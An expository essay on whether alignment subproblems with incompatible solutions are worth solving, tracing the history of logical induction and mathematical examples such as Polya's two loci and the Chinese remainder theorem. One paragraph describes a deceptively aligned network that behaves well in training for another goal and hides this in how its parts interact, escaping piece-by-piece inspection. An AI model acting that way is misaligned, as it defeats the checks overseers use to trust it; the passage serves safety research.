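# The research value of solving alignment subproblems whose solutions do not fit together

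## What it means for solutions to fit together

Problem decomposition means splitting a hard problem into smaller ones. ACCU's *Enodo, Divide et Impera*, an article for programmers, describes three steps: break the problem into sub-problems, solve each one independently, and combine the results. Quicksort, a common sorting algorithm, does this by moving the small values in a list to one side and the large ones to the other, then sorting each side independently. Combining the results takes no work because the sorted sides are already end to end. In research, things often go wrong at the combining step, when people have solved each half of a problem but can't find a way to have both solutions in the same object.

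Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people want, have disagreed about how much it matters that solutions fit together. In July 2021 the alignment researcher Abram Demski posted a map of the alignment problem on the forum LessWrong, with lines showing which sub-goals would together be enough for success. One commenter had doubts about this style of map, arguing that anyone can write down a complete set of necessary sub-goals, but the result will usually divide the problem poorly. The commenter wanted each subproblem to involve only a few components of the system, ideally just one.

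Present-day machine learning has some obvious components: the training data, the training objective (the score that training pushes the system to improve), the network's architecture, its starting parameters, and the training algorithm. Ideally, outer alignment, which means that the training objective captures what people want, would depend only on the objective. Inner alignment, which means that the trained system pursues that objective, would depend only on the architecture, the starting parameters and the algorithm. The commenter granted that neither problem currently separates this cleanly, and that some awkward part of each would first have to be removed. Separate teams could then design separate components without undoing each other's work, and a researcher working alone could solve one subproblem without making the next one harder.

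Demski agreed that such a division would be better, but thought that even a messy division is useful because naming the subproblems gives people something to try. Demski's example was logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Its inventor worked through subproblems to develop it, but no parts of the finished method correspond to them. By the same reasoning, Demski thought it would be worthwhile to achieve objective robustness (where a system keeps to its training objective in circumstances unlike those of its training) even if the method didn't fit with anyone else's solutions, because one way of achieving it can suggest others.

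The claim is attractive but hard to assess as it stands, partly because the two of them meant different kinds of division.

### Parts and properties

Division by component assigns each subproblem to a different part of the final system. Division by property splits the problem into conditions that a single system must meet. Alignment researchers usually call such a condition a desideratum.

A bicycle maker who gives the brakes to one workshop and the gears to another is dividing the work by component. A maker who wants a frame that is both light and stiff, and asks one workshop for a light frame and the other for a stiff one, is dividing it by property, and the second workshop helps much less. One workshop might make a light frame that bends, and the other a stiff frame that weighs twice as much. Each frame is a partial solution, which meets at least one of the conditions but not all of them.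 The maker needs a joint solution, a single frame that meets both, and can't get one by bolting these two together.

*An `AI in Design' View of Design* draws a similar distinction between structural decomposition, which splits an artifact into subcomponents, and functional decomposition, which starts from a set of elementary functions and then maps them to components. That mapping may not exist. Stopping the bicycle maps to the brakes, but lightness doesn't map to any particular part, because every part adds weight. The commenter may have been complaining that alignment researchers had listed properties and were hoping that each would have its own part.

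A list of conditions for alignment can also be sufficient but useless. Adding "the system is aligned" to any such list makes it sufficient, but it also makes every other condition redundant and leaves the problem as large as before. The conditions on a good list are therefore jointly sufficient, each needed, and each much easier to meet than the whole.

### Why independent parts save so much work

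Suppose a device has two parts and each part comes in ten versions, which makes 100 possible devices. An engineer who can test each part by itself needs at most 20 trials to find a working version of both. With six parts, there are a million possible devices, but the engineer needs at most 60 trials. In general, finding working versions of *k* parts with *m* versions each takes at most *k* × *m* trials if the parts can be tested separately, and up to *m* to the power *k* if they can't. *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, a post that proposes a way to split up alignment, makes the same point about degrees of freedom, the choices a designer still has open, which add up across independent subproblems but multiply if the problem isn't split.

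Dividing a problem into parts shortens the search only if each part can be tested separately. A bicycle lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 settings. A thief who can feel a click when a dial reaches its right digit needs at most 30 tries, but one who learns only whether the lock opens may need all 1,000, even though each dial can still be set independently.

It also depends on every good first part working with every good second part. If version 3 of the first part works only with version 7 of the second, testing the parts separately is no longer enough. A little dependence does no great harm. The ACCU definition allows some information to pass occasionally from one sub-problem to another, and if the second workshop can always find a match for whatever the first has chosen, 20 trials are still enough, ten to choose the first part and ten to find its match. The search takes more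 trials when some choices have no match, because the first workshop then has to start again.

Dividing a problem can help even when the parts affect each other. Suppose the computing time for planning delivery routes grows with the square of the number of visits. Planning a thousand visits together takes a million steps, while planning ten districts of a hundred visits each takes 10 × 100², or 100,000. The routes will be somewhat worse than the best ones for the whole area, because no van crosses a district line even where that would make sense. The planner can recover part of the loss by alternating between improving each district and improving the whole. This works because the district routes together already form a valid, though wasteful, plan for the whole area, whereas two bicycle frames do not form even a wasteful version of one good frame.

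Which choices can vary without disturbing the others is a feature of the problem, as *My decomposition of the alignment problem* stresses, so whoever divides the problem has to discover the independent parts and can't simply choose them. *The Plan − 2023 Version*, an alignment research agenda, makes the same point under the label "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". The point comes up in discussing the idea that large groups can do big things only by dividing a problem along narrow interfaces, so that each team deals with the others through a few specific channels. That idea may well be right, but large groups can't use it until somebody knows where the narrow interfaces are.

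*My decomposition of the alignment problem* divides a powerful AI into three components: a model of the world, a general search procedure that makes plans for whatever goal it receives, and a targeting process that picks the goal out of the world model. Most of the alignment work falls on the targeting process. But a goal that refers to things in the world model has to keep its meaning when the AI revises that model. The world model should therefore describe the world at several levels of detail and keep track of how the levels relate. Because the targeting process places this requirement on the world model, three teams could not develop the components without coordinating, even though the components are distinct.

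### Conditions as sets

When a problem is divided by property, there is only one object to find, so there are no separate searches whose effort could be added up. Solution sets are more useful here. Each condition's solution set contains everything that meets that condition, and the joint solutions are the objects that belong to every set.

Two people are looking for a whole number from 1 to 19 that is a multiple of both 4 and 6, and each takes one condition. The multiples of 4 are 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the multiples of 6 are 6, 12 and 18. If one person finds 8 and the other finds 18, each has solved their subproblem completely, but they cannot merge their answers. The sum is 26 and the average is 13, neither of which meets either condition. The number 12 meets both, but neither person has found it.

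Multiplying the two partial solutions gives 8 × 18 = 144, which is a multiple of both 4 and 6. The product of any pair of partial solutions would meet these two conditions, and only the limit of 20 rules out 144. Similarly, engineers often know how to get two properties at once if money, weight or computing time is unlimited. Whether two solutions can be merged may therefore depend on a condition that neither person was working on.

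Knowing a whole solution set helps much more than knowing only one member of it. In the search for a number that is a multiple of both 4 and 6, there are 19 candidates at the start. Finding that 8 is not a multiple of 6 and that 18 is not a multiple of 4 leaves 17. Someone who knows all the multiples of 4 has only four candidates left, and will find 12 by the third check if they go up in order.

Demski's claim is about a case between these two, in which a person has one example and remembers how they got it. If they reached 8 by adding 4 to 4, adding 4 again gives 12. If they reached it by doubling 4, the same method gives 16, 32 and 64, and it will never produce a multiple of 6, because doubling never introduces a factor of 3. Whether 8 is a useful step towards 12 therefore depends on the method that produced it, which can't be identified from the number alone.

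Adding a third condition, that the number must not be divisible by 12, leaves no solutions. Raising the limit from 20 to 20 million would not help, since every number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 12. This argument is an impossibility proof, a proof that a list of conditions has no joint solution. Yet any two of the three conditions can be met together. The number 12 meets the first two, 8 is divisible by 4 but not by 12, and 18 is divisible by 6 but not by 12. A research group that had met each condition singly and then every pair of them might reasonably think it was nearly done.

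### Three failures

Solutions can fail to fit together in at least two ways. In a missed overlap, a joint solution exists, but none of the known partial solutions is it, as with 8 and 18. In an empty overlap, as when the third condition is added, no joint solution exists, so further searching will not find one.

Composition means putting separately made parts together, and it fails when their properties do not survive. Driving on the left is safe if everyone does it, and so is driving on the right, but a road where some drivers keep left and others keep right is deadly. When two drivers meet, only two of the four possible pairs of habits are safe. Studying one driver at a time can establish at most that the driver's habit belongs to some safe pair. Making drivers better at keeping left or right would not help, because they all need to settle on the same side.

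The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, describes an adversarial version of this problem. An inspector might examine a neural network piece by piece and find every piece harmless, even though the network as a whole was deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaved well in training for the sake of some other goal. The deception would lie in how the pieces interact. ARC therefore requires each piece to be harmless by itself and unable to coordinate with the others towards a bad outcome. One way to make this precise is to require that the pieces be simple and independent. A single neuron is simple enough, given the activity that feeds into it, but it is not independent, because its behaviour is correlated with that of other neurons and with its own behaviour on other inputs. The same kind of independence allowed 20 trials to replace 100, but here safety depends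 on it as well as speed.

### What a researcher can tell from the inside

A person who cannot make 8 fit with 18 learns only that these two answers do not combine, whether or not the third condition is in force. They could fail because they missed a joint solution or because none exists. Someone can settle the question by producing a joint solution or by proving that there isn't one. With 19 candidates, they could also check them all, but the possible designs for an AI system cannot be listed and checked this way.

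Failure to find a joint solution is some evidence that none exists, though perhaps weaker evidence than it feels like. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a joint solution exists and that, if it does, each year of work has a 20% chance of finding it. After one year without success, the probability that it exists falls to about 44%, and after ten years to about 10%. If the yearly chance is instead 2%, ten years without success lower the probability only to about 45%. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the yearly chance, and hardly anyone working on an open problem knows whether 20% or 2% is closer to the truth.

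Failed composition is easier to notice, because people can put the parts together and see what happens. One collision shows that the two driving rules are incompatible. Good results are harder to interpret. When two drivers pass each other safely, this shows only that their own habits agree, and the next driver may follow a different rule. Bad results can also be misread. After enough collisions, a left-hand driver and a right-hand driver could conclude that safe two-way traffic is impossible, mistaking a failed composition for an empty overlap.

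The conditions may also be wrong. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* treats desiderata as open to revision and says researchers should test them by looking for counterexamples as well as use them to narrow the search. Perhaps the person who asked for a number not divisible by 12 only needed one not divisible by 24, in which case 12 was fine. An empty overlap therefore shows that the conditions can't all be met as written, but what the person wanted may still be possible.

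Researchers therefore usually have to decide whether to continue with a subproblem before they know which kind of failure they face, even though the value of their work depends heavily on the kind. If there is a missed overlap, the value depends on how much closer the 8 brings anyone to the 12, and on what they know about the 8 besides the number. If the overlap is empty, a partial solution may still be worth having, perhaps because it shows which condition to give up. If the parts fail only in combination, the value depends on how much of each survives when the connection between them changes.

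## Logical induction: separate properties, then one criterion

Scott Garrabrant, who invented logical induction, later wrote an account of the work with dates, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, so we can check Demski's example in some detail. Garrabrant wanted a single method that met two conditions. By May 2015 there was a separate solution for each, but the two did not fit together. Finding a joint solution took until February 2016, and that solution was not a combination of the earlier two.

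### Uncertainty about what one could work out

Suppose a computer is about to print whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. Someone who knows the program but hasn't done the calculation is uncertain about the output, though they could find out by calculating for long enough, without observing anything. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this logical uncertainty. Uncertainty about how a coin landed is empirical, because thinking alone can't resolve it.

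Probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin well, but not uncertainty about the digit. By one of its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. In logic, a provable statement follows from any statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". Anyone who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same applies to every theorem, however hard it is to prove, so the theory only describes reasoners who already know every theorem.

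Mathematicians are not like that, but they still make sensible guesses. Before anyone tries any divisors, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, as Yuan points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016). For a number of about a hundred digits, that is roughly 1 in 230, although nothing about the number is random. Several people have suggested suspending the law until someone proves that A implies B. That removes the absurdity but doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before then.

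A computer couldn't obey the law for all of arithmetic anyway. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can compute probabilities that add up properly for statements that exclude each other and also give 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The best a program can do is keep revising its probability for each statement so that it approaches the right value, with no guarantee of how close it is at any given time.

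### The two conditions

In logical induction, a program assigns a probability to every mathematical sentence each day, while a slower process proves theorems one by one.

Coherence in the limit requires the probability of each sentence to settle down to a final value. These values must obey probability theory, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute. In one method, described by Mercier and colleagues, a program goes through the sentences in order and accepts each one unless its negation follows from the axioms and the sentences already accepted. A contradiction may turn up later, so the program accepts sentences provisionally and goes back when it finds one, but its decision on any particular sentence eventually stops changing. This gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1, and averaging several such lists gives values in between. Garrabrant worked with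 the Demski prior, which Abram Demski published in 2012 and which is also computable and coherent in the limit.

The condition only weakly constrains a program's probabilities on any given day. A program could assign 100% to each of "this calculation outputs 0" and "this calculation outputs 1" until the day the calculation finishes, and still be coherent in the limit.

The other condition, the Benford test, requires good guesses before the answer is known. Garrabrant proposed it in 2014. The published version, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first is 27, the second is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of the third number.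 But by Benford's law, a fraction log₁₀(2) of the powers of 3, about 30.1%, start with a 1. For a program without time to calculate the digit, 30.1% seems the only reasonable probability. To pass the test, a program must assign "the first digit of the *n*th number is a 1" a probability that approaches 30.1% as *n* grows.

A programmer could pass this test by typing in 0.301, so there is also a general version. In that version, the program must find the fraction *p* of true sentences in every set that meets two conditions. A fast program can recognise the sentences in the set, and no fast program can pick out a subset where the fraction of true sentences differs noticeably from *p*. After *m* sentences, the allowed difference is roughly proportional to 1/√*m*, much as it would be for tosses of a weighted coin.

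The Benford test concerns the spreadsheet's diagonal, where the *n*th sentence meets the *n*th day, while coherence in the limit concerns the far right of each row. Each of the first two solutions did well in one of these places and badly in the other.

### From two algorithms to one idea

Garrabrant's discussion group in Los Angeles spent about six months failing to pass the Benford test. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed but was "really hacky and ugly". The published algorithm guesses the probability of a sentence by looking for a reference class, a set of similar sentences, some of which it can already settle. It then runs other programs to check whether any can separate out part of the class with a different frequency of true sentences, and it chooses the probability that best withstands these tests. Garrabrant and colleagues say they did not try to satisfy the probability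 axioms in the limit, and they call combining the two approaches an important next step.

By then Garrabrant was working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. Around May 2015 Garrabrant noticed that the algorithm did not obviously settle on a probability even for a single sentence. A small change of framework made it the same kind of object as the Demski prior, and the next goal was an algorithm that did both jobs. Part of the hope was that such an algorithm would have to be less hacky.

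One natural approach adapts Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. A June post by Garrabrant (2015), *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, had already described a version for mathematics. This version draws random programs, favouring short ones, until it finds one that has answered all the earlier questions correctly, and uses that program to answer the next. The method probably fails the Benford test, because it selects programs for being right about everything at once.

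The discussion under the post contains a simplified example. Two statements, A and B, are hard to settle, and each has a 30% chance of being true. C is the statement that A and B are either both true or both false, so its chance of being true is 0.3² + 0.7² = 58%. Suppose the programs must guess early on whether C is true, and 58% of them guess that it is. Later they have time to work out that A is true. A program that then has to answer B can be right about everything only if its answer matches its earlier guess about C. So 58% of the programs answer that B is true, when the right figure is 30%. Garrabrant suspected that any method that scores programs on how many answers they get right would fail the test, but had no proof.

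In July Garrabrant defined inductive coherence, a stronger version of coherence in the limit, as an intermediate goal. It has three requirements:

- The probability of a contradiction must approach 0.
- If a fast program can list sentences each of which provably implies the next, the probabilities along the diagonal must settle.
- If a fast program can list triples of sentences of which exactly one is provably true, the three probabilities on the *n*th day must add up to nearly 1.

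Together, these requirements imply coherence in the limit, but they also apply to the diagonal, as the Benford test does. Garrabrant had no algorithm that satisfied them either. A couple of months later, Benya Fallenstein showed that a modified Demski prior would.

A cleaner algorithm for the Benford test followed in November. It used "sleeping experts", which are hypotheses that give probabilities for some sentences and abstain on the rest. A hypothesis about first digits can then be useful without being right about anything else, which avoids the trouble with A, B and C. Garrabrant's history doesn't mention the June failure, so it is unclear whether that failure prompted the change. Garrabrant also noticed that a hypothesis with access to the overall forecast can abstain in another way, by copying the forecast wherever it has nothing to add.

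In December Garrabrant strengthened the Benford test to bring it closer to coherence, and the new algorithm failed the stronger version. By January 2016 there was a way to pass it, using a lemma that Jessica Taylor, a colleague at MIRI, had proved for something else.

Then, in February, Garrabrant saw that both conditions were special cases of a third. If the probabilities are prices at which anyone may bet, one type of gambler can exploit prices that fail the Benford test, and another type can exploit prices that are not coherent in the limit. The third condition is that no gambler with finite starting wealth can win without limit, and it implies the other two.

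### How a trader makes money from bad probabilities

In the finished theory, each sentence is a stock worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 40% is a price of 40 cents, and traders can buy or sell at that price.

Suppose the prices of a sentence and its negation have settled at 40 and 50 cents. A trader buys one share of each for 90 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains 10 cents. It can repeat this every day without limit, even if nobody ever finds out which sentence is true. If the prices added up to $1.10, it would sell both. The trader can also profit without limit from a price that never settles, by buying each time it falls below 40 cents and selling each time it rises above 60.

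Suppose the price of "the first digit is a 1" stays at 20 cents along the Benford sequence. If the trader buys one share in each of a thousand sentences, it pays $200 and eventually collects about $301. But the proofs may take a very long time to arrive, and a trader that kept buying in the meantime could run up unlimited debts. The trader in the published proof therefore never has more than about one share's worth of unsettled bets. It buys more slowly, but its profits still have no upper limit.

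The price might instead be 20 cents on some days and 45 on others. The trader then buys only on the 20-cent days and still profits, because by the definition of the test about 30% of the sentences from those days are true too.

The logical induction criterion generalises from these examples. A market satisfies it if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to work out its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. It exploits the market if its possible winnings have no upper limit while its possible losses stay limited. Many bets are still open on any given day, so the definition values a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that basic logic allows, given the theorems proved so far.

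### Building a market that no trader can beat

Such a market is difficult to build because traders look at the prices before they trade, while the prices have to take account of the trades. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true at 40 cents, so traders should buy it, but false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell it. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it buys or sells at every price.

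On the day of the February discovery, Taylor pointed out that they could require the traders' strategies to be continuous, so that a small change in price causes only a small change in the trade. A trader with a continuous strategy who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

The same idea works for many sentences at once. A rule can raise the price of whatever the trader would buy, lower the price of whatever it would sell, and keep every price between $0 and $1. If the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader only buys shares that already cost $1 and only sells shares that already cost nothing, so it can't gain. A program can't always find these prices exactly, but it can find prices close enough that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, which adds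 up to less than a dollar over all time.

This deals with one trader, but the criterion covers infinitely many. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by listing all the efficient traders and adding them into one combined trader, with smaller shares for traders further down the list. One trader's losses could cancel another's winnings, so each trader enters in many copies, with loss limits of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The shares are small enough that all the other copies together can never lose more than $2. If any trader could win without limit, the combined trader could too. But the daily prices keep the combined trader's winnings below $1, so no trader can exploit the market.

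### The seventeen conditions

The paper lists 17 conditions that various authors had proposed for reasoning under logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only conditions 1 and 12, and proved that formal versions of conditions 2 to 11 follow. These include conditions 2 and 4, the two that Garrabrant started from.

| | Condition | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
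| 1 | Computable approximability | A program can compute and refine the probabilities | Designed for |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | The settled probabilities obey probability theory | Follows |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Probabilities roughly respect known logical relations before any proof arrives | Follows |
| 4 | Statistical patterns | Probabilities match frequencies when there is nothing better to go on | Follows |
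| 5 | Calibration | About 80% of the sentences given 80% are true | Follows |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No lasting certainty without a proof | Follows |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Some probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Follows |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | Given enough time, predictions about as good as Solomonoff's ideal method | Follows |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Follows |
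| 10 | Introspection | Accurate probabilities about its own probabilities | Follows |
| 11 | Self-trust | Later probabilities count as better than present ones | Follows |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | No practical betting scheme can win without limit | Designed for |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Belief in a general claim approaches certainty as the examples seen approach all examples | Fails |
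| 14 | Efficiency | Fast enough to use | Fails |
| 15 | Decision rationality | Effort goes to the questions that matter for a decision | Fails |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true | Unclear |
| 17 | Old evidence | A new theory gains support from facts that people already knew | Unclear |

The proofs mostly have the same form as the two examples above. Suppose a fast program can list theorems that are easy to state but slow to prove. If their prices kept falling well below $1, a trader could buy the cheap ones, wait for the proofs, and repeat. So for large enough *n*, the price of the *n*th theorem must be close to $1 by day *n*, even if its proof arrives much later.

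It is impressive that so much follows from one criterion, but the count of ten probably makes the result look a little stronger than it is. Some of the conditions overlap (2 with 3, and 6 with 7), so they are not ten independent successes. They also hold only in the long run, so the market would still satisfy the criterion if someone set every price to zero on day 23. No program can calculate how long it will take before the price of a given theorem is close to $1. The paper calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

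Condition 13 is out of reach because no method can meet it together with 1 and 2. The algorithm fails condition 15 because no one can tell it to concentrate on a particular conjecture. This failure matters more for anyone hoping to model real mathematicians. The philosopher David Corfield complained under Yuan's post that it leaves out one of the most interesting questions: what gives a mathematician good reason to believe a conjecture. For condition 16, the market's prices must allow for a theorem to be false until the proof arrives. Those prices may well be sensible, but this is not guaranteed. For condition 17, a logical inductor (a market that meets the criterion) improves at finding patterns in old data, but only by going through every possible trader.

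### What carried over, and what caused the discovery

The finished algorithm has one routine that sets prices, one that limits losses and one that combines the traders. None of them specifically handles frequencies or coherence, so Demski was right that the subproblems don't correspond to parts of the solution. The algorithm drops the search through reference classes and everything from the Demski prior except the framework of giving probabilities directly to sentences. Inductive coherence, once a goal that needed its own algorithm, now follows from much stronger theorems.

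Two ideas did survive. Traders resemble the sleeping experts of November 2015 in that they can sit out at any time, but they don't have to predict anything. For example, if a sentence and its double negation have different prices, a trader can profit without any information about whether the sentence is true. Continuity came from earlier work outside both subproblems, on reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

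The most useful change was probably in how Garrabrant described the conditions. Averaging the probabilities from the two early algorithms would in general have spoiled both properties. But if each condition has the form "no gambler of this type can win without limit", combining them only requires putting both types on the same list, and the construction works for any list of continuous traders that a program can produce. This form describes a whole set of solutions in a way that makes the overlap easy to find, as it was for the person who knows all the multiples of 4 instead of just the number 8.

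It is harder to tell whether the work on separate conditions caused the discovery. Betting arguments for probability theory, known as Dutch book arguments, show that a bookie can extract money from anyone whose probabilities are incoherent. They go back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 had already called for a weaker version for reasoners who don't know every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues name these arguments as a key inspiration. When a reader of the history asked how much Dutch book theorems had mattered to the February insight, one person guessed somewhere between "very" and "crucially". Someone might therefore have reached the criterion by weakening the betting argument directly, without the Benford test or the Demski prior.

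Still, nobody found this version for nearly fifty years after Hacking's proposal. There are many ways to weaken a betting argument, and the two conditions let Garrabrant and Taylor tell whether they had a good one. On the day of the discovery, they checked that ruling out continuous gamblers was enough to pass the Benford test and to give a coherent limit. They could hardly have made that check a year and a half earlier, before the Benford test existed. This seems to me the best reason to think the subproblems helped, though stating them clearly may have helped as much as solving them.

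The evidence is one success, which the inventor described afterwards and which Demski chose as an example because it had worked. Garrabrant admits not remembering exactly which ideas came when. A list of similar projects that never led to a joint solution would help us judge how typical this one was, but the account doesn't include one.

It also only partly supports Demski's claim that a subproblem is worth working on even when the result doesn't fit with anyone else's. From May 2015, Garrabrant was trying to join the two conditions and kept changing each to bring it closer to the other. Demski, whose prior was one of the two solutions, was also a close collaborator, whom Garrabrant had met by luck at a local meetup. The Demski prior better supports the claim, because Demski published it two years before anyone had thought of the Benford test.

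### The theory in 2026

Logical induction is still mainly a theoretical model. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to logical uncertainty. Its example is an AI agent that must deal with an unfamiliar program and needs some degree of confidence about what the program will do before it can prove anything. How such an agent should act is a separate problem.

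Researchers in inductive logic have not settled on logical induction as the answer. Mercier and colleagues write that they are still unsure how to define a computable probability function that "learns *logically*", and suggest a middle ground between knowing every theorem and ignoring logic altogether. A logical inductor seems to be a candidate, since a program can compute its prices on every day and they become coherent only in the limit. But they also object to probabilities that a program can only approach in the limit, at no guaranteed rate, and this objection applies to a logical inductor's long-run prices.

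One idea that the final algorithm didn't use has since been developed separately. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies sequences of bits that are only partly predictable. For instance, every even bit might repeat the one before it while the odd bits follow no rule. Standard Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this pattern. With a reflective oracle, one can construct a hypothesis that predicts the even bits and copies the overall forecast on the odd ones. The overall forecast can do worse than this hypothesis only by a limited total amount, which depends on the length of the hypothesis's description. The two are identical on the odd bits, so any difference comes from the even bits, and the forecast has to learn the pattern there. Garrabrant noticed something close to this in November 2015, three months before finding a solution that didn't need it.

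## Mathematics: when partial answers can be joined

Garrabrant could join the two conditions for logical induction once each described a type of gambler to guard against, instead of a particular algorithm that worked. School geometry has a simpler version of this method, which George Polya calls the pattern of two loci in *Mathematical Discovery* (1981). A locus is the set of all points that meet a condition, so it is a solution set that one can draw.

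### Two circles and a triangle

Suppose someone wants to draw a triangle with sides 14, 13 and 15. They can draw the side of length 14 from (0, 0) to (14, 0). The third corner must then be 13 from the left end and 15 from the right end. Polya suggests keeping one of these conditions, dropping the other, and asking how the point can still move.

With only the first condition, the corner can be anywhere on the circle of radius 13 around the left end, x² + y² = 169. With only the second, it can be anywhere on the circle of radius 15 around the right end, (x − 14)² + y² = 225. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 28x = 140, so x = 5, and the third corner is at (5, 12) or its mirror image below the base, (5, −12).

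Two people who each brought only one example would do much worse. The point (0, 13) meets the first condition and (14, 15) meets the second. The point halfway between them, (7, 14), is about 15.7 from both ends of the base, so it meets neither condition.

The circles also show when there is no answer. If the other two sides had to be 5 and 6, the circles would be too small to meet, and the drawing would prove that no answer exists. A person with both circles can see whether they overlap, while the person who could not make 8 fit with 18 had no way to tell whether there was no overlap or they had just missed it.

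Polya gives an example of a reasonable split that doesn't help solve the problem, which is to draw a circle that touches two parallel lines and passes through a given point between them. Say the lines are at heights 0 and 10, and the point is (0, 2). One could look for all the centres equally far from the point and the lower line, and then for all those equally far from the point and the upper line. Each set is a parabola, and a ruler and compass can draw lines and circles but not parabolas. Polya calls this split "logically unobjectionable but nevertheless useless".

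A better method uses the fact that the circle must exactly fill the gap between the lines, so its radius is 5. The centre then lies on the line at height 5 and on a circle of radius 5 around the point, and these cross at (4, 5) and (−4, 5). The parabolas cross at the same two points, and someone using algebra could easily have found them that way. So whether a split is useful depends partly on the solver's tools, even if the problem determines which choices are independent.

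An overlap can also contain more than the solver wanted. To draw a circle inside a triangle, touching all three sides, Polya looks for a centre equally far from the three sides, extended into infinite lines. Four points meet this condition, but three are centres of circles outside the triangle. A solver who found only one of the four might not notice that the conditions were too loose.

### When one example of each is enough

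Some problems have a method for combining any two partial solutions. For example, suppose a number must leave remainder 2 on division by 3 and remainder 3 on division by 5. The numbers 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 meet the first condition, and 3, 8 and 13 meet the second, so 8 meets both. So do 23, 38 and every other number that differs from 8 by a multiple of 15.

The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees an answer of this kind whenever the divisors have no common factor greater than 1. With divisors 3 and 5, exactly one number from 0 to 14 has any given pair of remainders. If two different numbers had the same pair, their difference would be a multiple of 3 and of 5, and therefore of 15, so they couldn't both lie between 0 and 14. The 15 numbers in that range must therefore all have different pairs, and since there are only 3 × 5 = 15 possible pairs, each pair occurs once.

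Suppose we want a number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. If *a* meets the first condition and *b* meets the second, then 10*a* + 6*b* meets both. This works because 10 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and is a multiple of 5, while 6 is a multiple of 3 and leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. For example, 5 meets the first condition and 13 meets the second, and they combine to give 50 + 78 = 128, which meets both. Two people could therefore find *a* and *b* independently, and a third could combine their answers.

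In effect, the theorem makes a problem split by property behave like one split by component. Adding 10 to a number changes its remainder on division by 3 but not its remainder on division by 5. The two remainders can therefore be treated as separate parts, and splitting the search saves as much work as it would if they were.

The guarantee fails when the divisors share a factor. No number leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 and remainder 2 on division by 6, because the first condition makes it odd and the second makes it even. There are 24 pairs of remainders for 4 and 6, but the pairs repeat every 12 numbers, so half of them never occur. A pair is possible exactly when both remainders are odd or both are even. For instance, 9 leaves remainders 1 and 3. The shared factor of 2 fully explains the failure, because each remainder determines whether the number is even, and the two can conflict.

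### From remainders to exact solutions

Many problems in number theory are about whether an equation has a solution in rational numbers (whole numbers and fractions). There are infinitely many fractions to try, so it is often easier to start with remainders.

The equation x² + y² = 3z² has no solution in fractions except x = y = z = 0. Multiplying a solution in fractions by a common denominator gives a solution in whole numbers, so it is enough to consider whole numbers. A square leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 3, so x² + y² is a multiple of 3 only if x and y both are. The left side is then a multiple of 9, so z is also a multiple of 3. Dividing all three by 3 gives another whole-number solution, and the same argument applies to it. Only 0 can be divided by 3 indefinitely and remain a whole number, so x, y and z must all be 0.

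This argument looks at remainders on division by 3, 9, 27 and so on. The *p*-adic numbers, one system for each prime *p*, combine the remainders on division by every power of *p*. An equation has a *p*-adic solution if one can refine a solution in remainders on division by *p* to one for *p*², then *p*³, and so on without end. For x² = 2 and the prime 7, one can start with 3, because 3² = 9 is 2 more than a multiple of 7. Adding 7 gives 10, and 10² = 100 is 2 more than a multiple of 49. Adding twice 49 gives 108, and 108² = 11,664 is 2 more than a multiple of 343. The endless list 3, 10, 108, … defines a 7-adic square root of 2, much as the endless decimal 1.41421… defines a real one. Squares leave only 0, 1 or 4 on division by 5, so 2 has no 5-adic square root, which is enough to prove that no fraction squares to 2.

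Mathematicians call a solution local if it is in the real numbers or one of the *p*-adic systems, and global if it is rational. Every global solution is also a local solution in each of these systems. Going from local to global means joining infinitely many partial answers, one from each system, into a single rational solution.

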